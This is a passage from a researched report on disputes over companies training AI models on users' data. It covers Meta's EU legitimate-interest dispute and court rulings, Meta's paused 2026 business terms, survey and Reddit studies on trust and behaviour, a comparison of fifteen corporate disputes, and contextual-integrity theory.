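2. It needs the data for that purpose, because no less intrusive method would do the job.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

People then have a legal right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Meta went further in 2025 and said it would honour every objection. In practice this works much like an opt-out rule, except that the company must pass the test before it starts.

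noyb held that Meta needed consent. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising, and noyb saw no reason why AI training should be treated more leniently. It also attacked the second step. Meta has some 400 million monthly users in the EU, so if a tenth of them agreed, noyb argued, it would have plenty of text from which to learn European languages. That argument has force if Meta mainly needs a large amount of text. It is weaker if Meta needs a representative sample, as Twitch could also argue.

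The third step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. Suppose that in 2012 a man wrote a public Facebook post about a hospital stay. He knew that strangers could read it, but he could hardly have expected the company to train a chatbot on it more than a decade later. The post also contains health data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

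Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a common view. In December 2024 the board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which accepted that legitimate interest can justify training and left the national authorities to apply the three-step test case by case.

The board listed facts that bear on people's expectations, including whether the data was public, their relationship with the company, and whether they knew their data was online. It also listed measures that could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as masking personal details, leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and using it, and offering from the start an opt-out that requires no reasons. Meta's 2024 form did not meet the last of these because it asked people to justify opting out.

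The board also did not accept that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To claim that it is, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority could fine it or order it to erase the dataset or even the model. An erasure order would be similar to the remedy the US Federal Trade Commission used against Everalbum and Ring.

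When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would restart, it said the board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". That overstates the opinion, which set out general criteria and did not assess Meta's plan.

### The restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta told Europeans by email and in its apps that training would begin on 27 May 2025, about six weeks after the announcement. It argued that its models needed to learn European dialects, local knowledge and humour, and pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. It again limited the plan to public posts and comments by adults, and people's exchanges with its AI. On 21 May the Irish regulator noted that Meta had improved its notices, made the form easier to use and added filters. The regulator asked Meta to report by October on how the safeguards were working.

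The consumer-protection organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. In weighing that interest against users' rights, the court counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

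Sensitive data was the hardest part of the case. The court considered that people who post publicly about their own health have made that information public themselves, which the GDPR treats as an exception to its ban on using sensitive data. The exception does not cover someone whose illness a friend has described in a post. For such third parties the court held, in effect, that the ban applies only once they ask for their data to be removed. It adapted this reasoning from cases about search engines, but the comparison is imperfect because Meta cannot remove one post's influence from a trained model as easily as a search engine can remove a link.

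The court also considered the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms, which bars them from combining a person's data across services without consent. It decided that putting Facebook and Instagram posts in one training set did not count as combining data, because Meta was not linking the posts to build a profile of anyone.

The ruling came in urgent proceedings, in which a court examines the case only provisionally. A few days later, Hamburg's data-protection authority dropped the urgent action it had been preparing, in favour of a common European approach. In August 2025 a higher court in Schleswig rejected a request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the court did not consider the matter urgent, so that decision does little to clarify whether training needs consent. Only the Court of Justice could give a final answer for the whole EU.

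Meta was therefore able to train on Europeans' posts without asking them. Even if a person objects, Meta can still train on a public photo or comment in which they appear if someone else posted it. Objections on Twitch are similarly limited.

Even the option to object can be hard to find. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 404 Media, October 2026) describes two Instagram users who objected and received emails approving their requests. From the United States, Cole could see the option only by using software that made the computer appear to be in London, and Meta's form then returned an error. Nobody had explained whether eligibility depended on the user's location or on where the account was created.

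### Private messages, chatbot conversations and photos

Many users feared that Meta was also training on their private messages. Meta says it does not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat chooses to share them with its AI. One member of a group can make that choice for everyone. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption gives people some protection beyond Meta's promise, but a message sent to the chatbot has to reach Meta's servers to get an answer.

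Meta trains on conversations with its chatbot. Users in the EU can opt out by filing an objection, but Americans cannot. A person may regard a question about a divorce as more private than any post, yet Meta's rules protect it less than a photo shared with friends.

Unpublished photos caused separate alarm in June 2025, when TechCrunch reported that Facebook was asking some users to let it regularly upload pictures from their camera rolls to its servers. Facebook would use the pictures to suggest collages and AI-edited versions. Anyone who agreed also accepted terms that let Meta's AI analyse the pictures, including facial features. The feature was opt-in, but someone who tapped "Allow" while making a Facebook story might not have realised that it covered unpublished pictures.

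Meta told The Verge that it was not training on these photos during the test, but it did not rule out doing so later. When it launched the feature in the United States and Canada that October, Meta said it would store and process camera-roll photos but would not train on them unless the user edited them with its AI tools or shared them. No outsider has checked this, and the promise no longer applies once a user makes a single AI edit.

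### The commercial terms of October 2026

The second postponed plan was a set of new commercial terms for anyone who used Meta's platforms for business purposes such as advertising, selling products or managing a Page. Meta published a preview of the terms, which were due to take effect on 30 October 2026, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported on them on 15 October. The terms allowed Meta to send crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, to any website associated with a business account. Meta could then "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to develop, improve and "train" its products, as quoted in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026).

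Most of this material was public, like the posts in the 2024 dispute, but it was on the businesses' own sites, not Meta's. A newspaper with a Facebook page would have given Meta rights over its whole archive, and an illustrator whose Instagram profile linked to an online portfolio would have given it rights over the portfolio. Some of the material was not public. Meta could also create "test credentials", which the trade group News/Media Alliance feared would let it register accounts and get past registration walls. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would use them to get past paywalls.

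Businesses accepted Meta's terms by continuing to use its platforms. A business that objected had to stop using them commercially and give up its audience there. Atlassian's customers could pay for a plan that let them refuse to share metadata, but Meta offered no such plan.

Meta answered that publishers could still block its crawlers through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,000 American publishers, gave several reasons why this would not work in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta had not promised in the terms to obey the file or to use only crawlers that identify themselves. Publishers also generally have to admit the crawler that serves Meta's advertising system for their advertisements to work, and the terms did not restrict what Meta could do with the pages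 that crawler collected.

The day after Nieman Lab's report, Meta deleted "train", the word that had caused most of the alarm, and limited the use of collected content to "advertising and business products". The change did not prohibit training, because a company can train a model to "develop" an advertising tool, and Meta did not define which products it meant. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by the News/Media Alliance, considered the wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". WeTransfer had also removed its reference to machine learning while keeping a licence to improve its service.

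Meta maintained that the update did not widen its rights. This may have been partly true for advertisers, since the advertising terms already in force let Meta crawl their sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). But the new commercial terms would have covered businesses that had never bought an advertisement. It is not publicly known whether Meta has used its existing permission to train on advertisers' pages.

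### The Norwegian injunction and the British inquiry

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, was of limited use to publishers because it protects individuals. An illustrator could object to training on a portfolio that identifies them, but a newspaper company has no such right over its archive. Publishers turned instead to the courts and to competition law, which restricts what a company with great market power may demand of its customers.

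Ten Norwegian media companies, including the public broadcaster NRK, TV 2 and Schibsted, asked the Oslo District Court to block the terms, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026). They announced the request on 27 October. The next day the court temporarily barred Meta's Irish subsidiary from introducing the change until a final ruling on its legality, as ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) reports. *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), from the country's publishers' association, MBL, presents the order as a win for collective action by the industry. Acting together probably mattered, since a local paper that depends on Facebook for readers has good reason not to sue Meta alone.

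Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 30 October. It will first consider whether Meta holds a dominant position in a British market and, if so, whether its terms abuse that position by imposing unfair conditions. The CMA (2026) expressed concern that Meta could use businesses' content for its AI features without giving them a choice, but it has not decided whether Meta broke the law. The inquiry covers both the existing terms and the revisions (CMA, 2026, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*), so Meta cannot end it simply by abandoning the revisions. Meta said it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

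### Which pressure moved Meta

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on Meta | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Nieman Lab reports on the terms | |
| 16 October | | Deletes "train" and narrows the permitted uses |
| 21–22 October | British politicians and German publishers appeal to regulators; News/Media Alliance demands withdrawal; a competition complaint reaches the European Commission | |
| 23 October | CMA already in contact with Meta | Moves the date from 30 October to 20 November |
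| 27 October | Norwegian companies announce their court action | |
| 28 October | Oslo court issues its order | Promises to consult the industry first |
| 30 October | CMA opens its investigation | |
| 2–5 November | | Pauses the terms with no new date |

Meta almost certainly deleted "train" in response to press coverage and the first complaints. It did so within a day, before any known action by a court or regulator. Cole places the deletion after the postponement, but the News/Media Alliance had already discussed it in its letter of 22 October, and *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) dates it to 16 October.

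Regulators probably had more to do with the postponement than publishers did. The CMA says the delay followed "active engagement" with the authority. The CMA has an interest in taking credit, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns*, cites Reuters for a similar account, that Meta was giving British and EU regulators time to get clarity. Publishers had escalated their campaign in the two days before, so they could still have been the main cause. Meta seems to have acted in a hurry. Its British preview page still showed the old date on the evening of 23 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*.

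The final pause is harder to explain. On 28 October Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote on X that the company did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation" and might miss the November date. Tameez places this post before the Norwegian order, but both came on the same day, and Meta already knew it was facing a court case. The CMA dates the pause to Stone's post, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, reported it on 2 November. Meta's formal notice was online by 5 November. If the pause began with Stone's post, the CMA's formal investigation and a Brazilian court order Tameez mentions came too late to have caused it.

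The Norwegian order presumably bound Meta only in Norway, so it alone would not explain a worldwide pause. US Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in late October asking him to withdraw the terms, but they could not compel him to. Meta most likely expected similar actions in other countries and found it simpler to stop everywhere than to run different terms in each. Its discussions with regulators and advertisers were private, so outsiders can't tell which of them persuaded it.

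In both disputes, Meta paused when an authority or court could stop it or might soon be able to. The 2024 comparison between Europe and the United States is stronger evidence for this than the order of events in October 2026, because Meta was pursuing the same kind of training in both places. Protest also mattered because it brought the plans to the attention of regulators, who had powers the protesters lacked. noyb's complaints came eight days before the European pause, and the CMA opened its case after hearing from publishers and other businesses.

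Meta told businesses that its existing terms remained in effect, so the training permission that Southern found in the advertising terms survived the pause. On 18 November it set out a three-stage consultation, and it expects to show publishers and regulators a revised text in early 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026). The first stage of the CMA's inquiry is due to run until January.

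## What surveys and studies show about trust and behaviour

Campaigners, publishers and artists fought Meta's plans in public, but most of the company's users never said what they thought. Surveys of random samples are the best evidence of what people like them think. US surveys show very little trust in AI companies, and no clear fall in that trust between 2024 and 2026. Chatbot use rose over the same period.

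### Trust in AI companies

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", repeating a question it had asked in August 2024.

| Confidence in companies | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% |
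| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

In both years, 59% had little or no confidence. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, however, rose from 62% to 67%.

The question about companies covers far more than data, so a person who answered "none" may have been thinking of lost jobs or faked videos. On a more relevant question in the survey, 71% said the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. But these answers also reflect fears of hacking and fraud, and Pew gave no earlier figure for comparison.

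Two readings 18 months apart could miss a temporary drop in confidence. The second reading also came before GitHub, Atlassian, Twitch and Meta announced their changes in 2026, so it cannot show how people reacted to them.

A much larger international survey does point to a fall in trust. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by University of Melbourne researchers and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mostly in late 2024. It found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried. This is consistent with the American figures, because much of the fall may have come before August 2024, as ChatGPT made AI familiar. The Melbourne figures measure trust in AI systems, including whether their answers are correct, so they are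 limited evidence of whether people trust companies with their data.

Chatbot use has grown despite low trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Between those surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The newer question probably leaves out some people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real rise may be larger.

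Many chatbot users must expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Since 71% of adults expect this and 51% do not use chatbots, at least 20% of adults both expect it and use chatbots, which is about two in five users. The true share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that all non-users expect it too, and some must have given other answers.

### How often people complain about training

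Surveys record only the answers to questions that researchers thought to ask. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what people complain about unprompted. They collected 5.7 million posts written on the discussion site Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a Google language model to pick out those describing a harm or worry caused by AI. The model selected about 575,000 posts and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. It could place a post in several.

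One of the narrower categories, "Model Training Data Consent Violations", contains 8,091 posts, about 1.4% of the collection and 11% of the 73,815 posts on privacy. Exposure of personal information drew 36,045 posts and surveillance drew 21,638. Training data consent drew slightly fewer posts than grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion, which had 8,477.

People in the training category described "horror" at learning that companies were using their data. Some said their settings had reset after an update, as ChatGPT and Twitch users also reported in 2026. Others were looking for filters that would make their pictures useless for training.

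The figure of 8,091 is a rough guide at best, for several reasons:

- The category's definition refers to developers who scrape art, writing and biometric data from the web. Posts by customers angry about a setting ended up alongside posts by artists who had never used the service.
- The model counted some complaints about training elsewhere. The category for leaks of business secrets, for instance, covers tools that feed a company's code into shared training data.
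- When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had flagged as describing a harm, about 30% did not describe one. They accepted this error rate to avoid missing unusual complaints, and expected the later sorting to remove the mistakes.
- They checked the sorting on only 60 posts, too few to show how accurate any single category is.

Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest proportion of posts about AI harms, so their percentages do not describe Reddit as a whole. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public. The researchers did the work at Google, which trains on chatbot conversations by default, but they described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

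An earlier study, *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025), covered about 2.5 million posts and comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to July 2024. Only 30,240, or 1.2%, were about security or privacy. Of these, 43.7% concerned what data companies collect, 28.9% security flaws, and 22.5% how companies use the data, including for training and sharing with third parties. Transparency and control, such as settings that were on by default or hard to find, accounted for 11.1%.

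These small shares may understate how many people mind, because someone who objects to training may switch it off and never write about it, while someone whose chatbot makes mistakes may complain every week. Neither collection is a representative sample of users, and nor are the votes on GitHub's announcement, so the studies are better evidence of what people object to than of how many object.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether news events set off more discussion by comparing the daily number of posts in the seven weeks before and after each of 38 events. Worries about third parties rose after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and discussion of European privacy law rose when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Posts about security increased after a fault that same month showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Because the events were so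 close together, the seven-week periods overlap, and the method cannot cleanly separate their effects. It also measures only how much people wrote, not whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT.

### Users who accept training

Some users welcome training on their data. Ali and colleagues quote one forum user who wrote, "I'd give them all my data to improve the bot if I could!" Others in the forum complained that European privacy law had delayed new features, and one was annoyed that they weren't allowed to waive its protection.

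The researchers call these users privacy-dismissive and describe three other attitudes. Cautious users remove names from what they type, turn training off or run a model on their own computer. Inquisitive users ask how the company handles their data, sometimes by asking the chatbot itself, which is not a reliable source on its maker's practices. Resigned users dislike having their data collected but see no point in resisting. "At some point, I gave up," one wrote. Ali and colleagues estimated how common each concern was but not each attitude, so their study doesn't show whether the resigned outnumber the dismissive.

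Interviews show in more detail how people form these views. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Ten mainly used Replika. The interviews took place in February and March 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

Most of the AI companion users studied did not express strong, continuing concern about training, even though people tell companions about their health, their families and their sex lives. One said, "I'm okay with AI companies using information to improve," but added that past security breaches had left them uneasy. Several thought that sharing more would give them better conversations and help the company build better companions. At least two worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having them, because a companion that forgot its history would no longer be the same.

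Despite this acceptance, participants gave false names, signed up with separate email addresses and withheld photographs or government identity numbers. Some trusted the companion but not the company that ran it. They felt in control of what they typed but doubted they could get anything deleted afterwards.

Chiu and Foote interviewed only fifteen people, too few to show how common any of these views is. All were aged 18 to 44, and most had already formed an attachment to a chatbot. The study also included only people who had used an AI companion within the previous three months, which excluded anyone who had quit over privacy before then. Those people would be the clearest examples of concern leading to action.

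### What people do

Avoiding chatbots altogether is the most common response for which there are good figures. In a Pew Research Center survey, 54% of the 2,502 respondents who did not use chatbots said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason. That 54% amounts to more than a quarter of all American adults. But 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and respondents could name more than one. Concern about data may therefore have been decisive for far fewer than 54%, because many of these people would not use a chatbot even if they trusted the company.

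Another question is whether people who already use a service change their habits when they learn what it does. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), West, Cagiltay and colleagues showed 21 people how Instagram and TikTok analyse pictures on a phone. Using models extracted from the apps, participants could point a camera at their own faces and watch the results. TikTok's model estimated a person's age and gender as soon as the camera opened, before they had recorded anything. Instagram's scored each photo a person selected against more than 500 concepts. The apps were analysing the pictures, not training models on them, and the researchers did not know what the companies did with the results.

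Immediately afterwards, six people expected to change their behaviour. Two weeks after the last interview, 17 of the 21 answered a follow-up survey, and eight said they had changed something, including four who had not expected to. The changes included using Instagram less, posting fewer identifying details and stopping the apps from accessing the camera and microphone. One person had moved some of their time to Reddit, which licenses its users' posts for AI training.

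This is encouraging evidence that a concrete demonstration can have more effect than a privacy policy. It is weak evidence of how large the effect is:

- The study had no comparison group, so some people might have cut back anyway.
- The participants reported their own behaviour to researchers who had just shown them something alarming, and nobody checked their phones.
- If the four who did not reply had changed nothing, the share falls from 8 in 17 to 8 in 21, or 38%.
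- West and colleagues recruited through a university's email list, and 19 of the 21 had a degree.

### Cancellations and opt-outs

None of these studies counted cancellations or opt-outs, and reports of people leaving a service, such as those during the Slack dispute, rarely include figures. Even public promises to leave are unreliable, since most of the X users in Liu's study who announced their departure kept posting.

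Public complaints are especially hard to interpret because people cancel subscriptions all the time. A service with a million subscribers that loses 2% of them in an ordinary month has 20,000 cancellations without any controversy. If 500 people post screenshots of their cancellations after a change of terms, the protest will look large online, but it would add at most 2.5% to the usual number, and less if some of them were already planning to leave. It is also possible that 5,000 people might leave over the same terms without anyone outside the company knowing.

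To measure how many users left because of the dispute, a researcher would need monthly cancellations before and after it. They would also need the same figures for a similar service that had not changed its terms, because a price rise or a new competitor could also drive people away. Growth in total users doesn't show how many left over the dispute. The share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% a year later, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but it might have risen further if OpenAI had not trained on conversations by default. Their survey has no earlier figures for Claude, so it cannot show whether Anthropic lost users after its reversal in August 2025.

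Opt-out rates should be easier to establish. A company knows how many accounts have a training switch turned off, and could publish the number without revealing anything about individuals. Without that number, outsiders have to guess from how people respond to other choices, such as cookie notices and Apple's tracking prompt. A low opt-out rate would also be hard to interpret, as a low opt-in rate would have been at Twitch.

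### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. In an early study with that title, published in 2007, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal details they would give a company. Weeks later a market researcher asked them for the same details, and they gave considerably more than they had predicted. Chatbot users seem to behave the same way. In the Pew Research Center survey, 42% of them had asked for medical advice and 20% for emotional support, although most US adults expect AI to make their information less secure.

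The simplest explanation is that people don't care as much as they say. It is easier to express concern in a survey than to give up a useful tool. The dismissive users on Reddit fit this explanation, as does the person in West and colleagues' study who saw no danger in Instagram's model because they did not work at a military base and had no state secrets.

Chiu and Foote reject the idea that people who worry about privacy but keep using chatbots are irrational or inconsistent. They argue that users weigh an immediate and certain benefit, such as comfort late at night, against a distant and uncertain harm, and then reduce the risk by withholding their names. On this view, users' worry shows in what they leave out, so counting only cancellations would miss it. The argument is convincing for careful users, but weaker for those who said they overshared by mistake because the companion seemed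 so friendly.

Resignation is a different explanation, because a resigned person has not accepted the bargain. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed about 1,500 Americans and found that 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Chiu and Foote describe the same attitude among companion users, some of whom assumed companies already had everything and saw no reason to make an effort.

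If people don't act because they feel resigned, they should be more likely to act once they see a step that might work. One participant in the social media study said in an interview that they had "already been compromised" and doubted that stopping would make much difference. In the follow-up survey, the same person reported using social media less and restricting what the apps could access. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that resigned people can still act when the problem becomes specific.

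People may also stay because they have nowhere better to go. An employee cannot leave Slack without leaving the job, and Ali and colleagues found ChatGPT users who complained that their only alternative to accepting new terms was to delete their accounts. Switching chatbots is only a limited solution, since the main American developers all train on consumer conversations by default. A person can run a model at home, but that takes a suitable computer and some skill. A lack of alternatives is a poor explanation for why people stay on services they use for amusement, which they could give up without losing a job or their files.

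The effort of refusing is the easiest of these explanations to test, because companies can change it and measure the result. ChatGPT users once had to give up their saved chat history to keep their conversations out of training, and one subscriber quoted by Ali and colleagues found that a paid data-analysis tool would not work without chat history. OpenAI later separated the two settings, and it could check its own records to see whether many more people then turned training off. If they did, the earlier low rate reflected what users had to give up rather than indifference.

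## What the cases share, where they differ and why they recur

If most users stay regardless of what they say about privacy, a company can expect to outlast a protest over AI training. Some companies have done so, and others gave way within days. The table compares 15 disputes in the order they began. The "Days" column counts from the first widely shared complaint to the company's first public reply.

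| Case | What the text allowed | Did training take place? | Data | Default | Who could refuse | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evernote, 2016 | Staff reading notes to check machine learning | No, plan dropped before it began | Private | On | User | 1 | Made opt-in |
| Zoom, 2023 | Training on calls, chats and files | No, according to Zoom | Private | On once a host enabled AI features | Account owner | 1 | Training ruled out |
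| Dropbox, 2023 | Sending files to OpenAI for answers, not training | No, according to Dropbox | Private | On in most countries | User | 1 | Apology; setting kept |
| Slack, 2024 | Developing "AI/ML models" | Yes, predictive models | Private | On | Workspace owner, by email | About 1 | Reworded; training kept |
| Adobe, 2024 | Reviewing files and improving services | Not generative models, according to Adobe | Private | No setting | Nobody, short of quitting | Under 7 | Generative training ruled out |
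| Meta, Europe, 2024 | Training on posts | Yes, from May 2025 | Public | On | User, by objecting | 8, to the pause | Paused, then resumed |
| X, 2024 | Training Grok on posts | Yes | Mostly public | On | User, on the website | A few | Kept; partly suspended in the EU |
| LinkedIn, 2024 | Training on profiles and posts | Yes | Mostly public | On outside Europe | User | A few | Kept, later extended |
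| WeTransfer, 2025 | Improving moderation models and new services | No, according to WeTransfer | Private | No setting | Nobody, short of quitting | About 2 | Clause withdrawn |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Training on chats | Yes | Private | On, in a compulsory choice | User | Explained in advance | Kept |
| Gmail, 2025 | Improving "smart features" | Not Gemini, according to Google | Private | On in most countries | User | 1 | Denial; settings kept |
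| GitHub, 2026 | Training on Copilot interaction data | Yes | Often private | On | User | Explained in advance | Kept |
| Atlassian, 2026 | Improving products and AI for all customers | Policy in force since August | Private | Depends on plan | Administrator; metadata only on Enterprise | Explained in advance | Kept |
| Twitch, 2026 | Training Amazon's generative models | Yes, at least prototypes | Mostly public | On | Channel owner | 0 | Kept |
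| Meta, business terms, 2026 | Copying and training on business websites | Not under the new terms | Mostly public | Accepted by continued use | Nobody, short of giving up business use | 1 | Paused |

ChatGPT is missing from the table because OpenAI had not changed its terms before the September 2026 dispute. The table's entries saying that no training took place are based on the companies' own accounts.

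The speed of a company's reply is a poor guide to the outcome. Twitch, for example, replied the same day but changed nothing. In all four disputes over users' public posts or streams, the company went on to train on them. Outcomes varied much more when the data was private. At Zoom, Slack, Atlassian and Twitch, the person who could refuse was often not the person whose words the company might use.

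### The usual sequence

Most accounts of these disputes describe the same five steps:

1. The company changes its terms, policy or settings with little or no notice.
2. Someone notices, often much later, and posts a screenshot.
3. The post spreads, and people shorten or exaggerate it as they pass it on.
4. The company explains what it meant.
5. The company rewrites the text, or keeps its plan.

The second step is usually the slowest. Zoom's clauses were online for about 126 days before Stack Diary wrote about them, X trained on posts for 80 days before a user's warning went viral, and Adobe's new wording went largely unnoticed for more than three months. Once the changes drew attention, each company replied within days.

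By the third step, a post can keep circulating after the text it describes has changed. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, the exaggerated Facebook posts about Zoom repeated a message that had spread on X on 6 August 2023. People kept copying it after Zoom had limited the clause.

Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer went through all five steps in order. Most of the other cases depart from the sequence somewhere:

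- Slack had not changed its text for months, and Dropbox's wording already ruled out the training people feared. Google had reworded its Gmail settings but said its use of data was the same.
- X, LinkedIn and Twitch began training, or turned on the setting that allowed it, before they updated their terms to match.
- Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian explained their plans first, so nobody had to discover them.
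- In both Meta disputes, regulators, courts or publishers took over from users before the company paused.

The full sequence therefore occurs mostly in disputes over vague contracts. When a company announces that it will train on user data, the argument starts at the last step.

### Whether users misread the text

The companies usually explain the anger as a misreading. That explanation fits Dropbox and Gmail well but WeTransfer only in part, because its licence was broad enough to allow the training that users feared.

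City AM's *What WeTransfer’s terms of service backtrack tells us about AI* says that most lawyers see the WeTransfer clause as standard risk management, while most creative workers see it as a "data grab". It describes the same pattern at Zoom, Adobe, Slack and Dropbox, with users taking flexible legal language for overreach. But the cases are very different, since Slack did train models on its users' data, while Dropbox had promised that its partners would not do so.

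GitHub's users did not misunderstand its plan in this way. The company listed the data it would collect, and the most popular comment under its announcement disputed the default, not the facts. Twitch's product chief confirmed on camera what streamers suspected. Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian all explained their plans weeks or months ahead and still faced complaints, which suggests that misunderstanding did not cause most of the anger.

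### Contextual integrity

Philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation for both kinds of case. It holds that every social setting has norms about information, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) distinguishes norms about what information is appropriate to collect in a setting from norms about where it may go next. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

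Later versions of the theory break each transfer of information into five parts. The woman who asked a chatbot to summarise her doctor's letter shows how they work:

| Part | Summarising the letter | Training on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The team that stores her chats |
| Recipient | The company, to run its model | The company's model developers and, possibly, users of the next model |
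| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Condition | Only to answer her request | To improve a product for everyone |

The letter is the same in both columns, but three of the five parts have changed. On this theory, she can reasonably object to the training even if nobody reads the letter and the model never repeats it.

The theory is especially useful for public posts, because defining privacy as secrecy would leave no grounds to complain that X trained on posts any stranger could read. Nissenbaum developed the theory partly to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, she writes that people care most about ensuring that information "flows appropriately", a passage quoted by Internet2, a consortium of American universities. Someone who posted a joke for followers in 2015 accepted that strangers might read it, but had no reason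 to expect it to be used to train a commercial chatbot.

Evernote's users made a similar distinction before generative AI was common. One customer quoted in *Evernote Is Backtracking on Its Controversial New Privacy Policy* (Vanian, 2016) was closing an account that held nothing worth reading, because "its the principle".

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) also doubts that better notices can solve the problem. She argues that notice and consent wrongly assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they accept a contract. Slack's customers, for example, accepted an analysis of their messages "to find patterns" in 2020, when hardly any of them could have foreseen what software would learn to do with text. She proposes that society instead set rules for each setting about what companies may collect and pass on, whatever users have agreed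 to.

The theory of contextual integrity has trouble with data that means little by itself. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum concedes that mouse clicks and bare location coordinates seem to fall outside the theory's norms because they have no obvious meaning. This may be why Zoom's claim over technical readings and Adobe's analysis of how people use its products drew much less protest than the companies' claims over content. Atlassian's "metadata" is a harder case because it includes phrases that employees typed, which do have meaning.

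The other difficulty is that norms change. GitHub defended its reversal by pointing to industry practice, and Mike Minton of Twitch said nearly every service trains by default. If people come to expect training everywhere, a theory based on expectations might no longer give grounds to object to it. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice also has to serve the purposes of its setting. A spam filter trained on email improves email, and captions trained on streams help viewers. A video generator that Amazon sells to advertisers does nothing for Twitch, so training it on streams would still be objectionable under the theory.

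### Control, pay and replacement

Three other explanations each account for part of the anger. People may object to losing control, to working without pay, or to helping build a product that could replace them.

Loss of control best explains why so many complaints were about on/off settings. On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, Ali and colleagues found users who suspected companies of designing policy changes to exploit default settings, and one who reported that an update had reversed an earlier refusal. Evernote's response provides a test of this explanation, because the company kept its machine learning and only stopped assuming consent, and there is no sign that the protest continued. But loss of control does not explain everything, since GitHub's users could refuse for free and keep every feature, and Gmail's users could turn off the features that alarmed them.

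Not being paid for their data matters most to people who make things for a living or already pay for the service. TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers an AI training opt-out* (2026) lists the lack of compensation among streamers' grievances, and one GitHub subscriber asked for a discount. Lack of payment hardly explains the protests over Zoom or Dropbox, where nobody wanted to be paid for a recorded meeting or a tax return. Payment might not have satisfied the artists either. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, quoted by City AM, welcomed WeTransfer's retreat and insisted that companies need its members' permission, but did not mention a fee.

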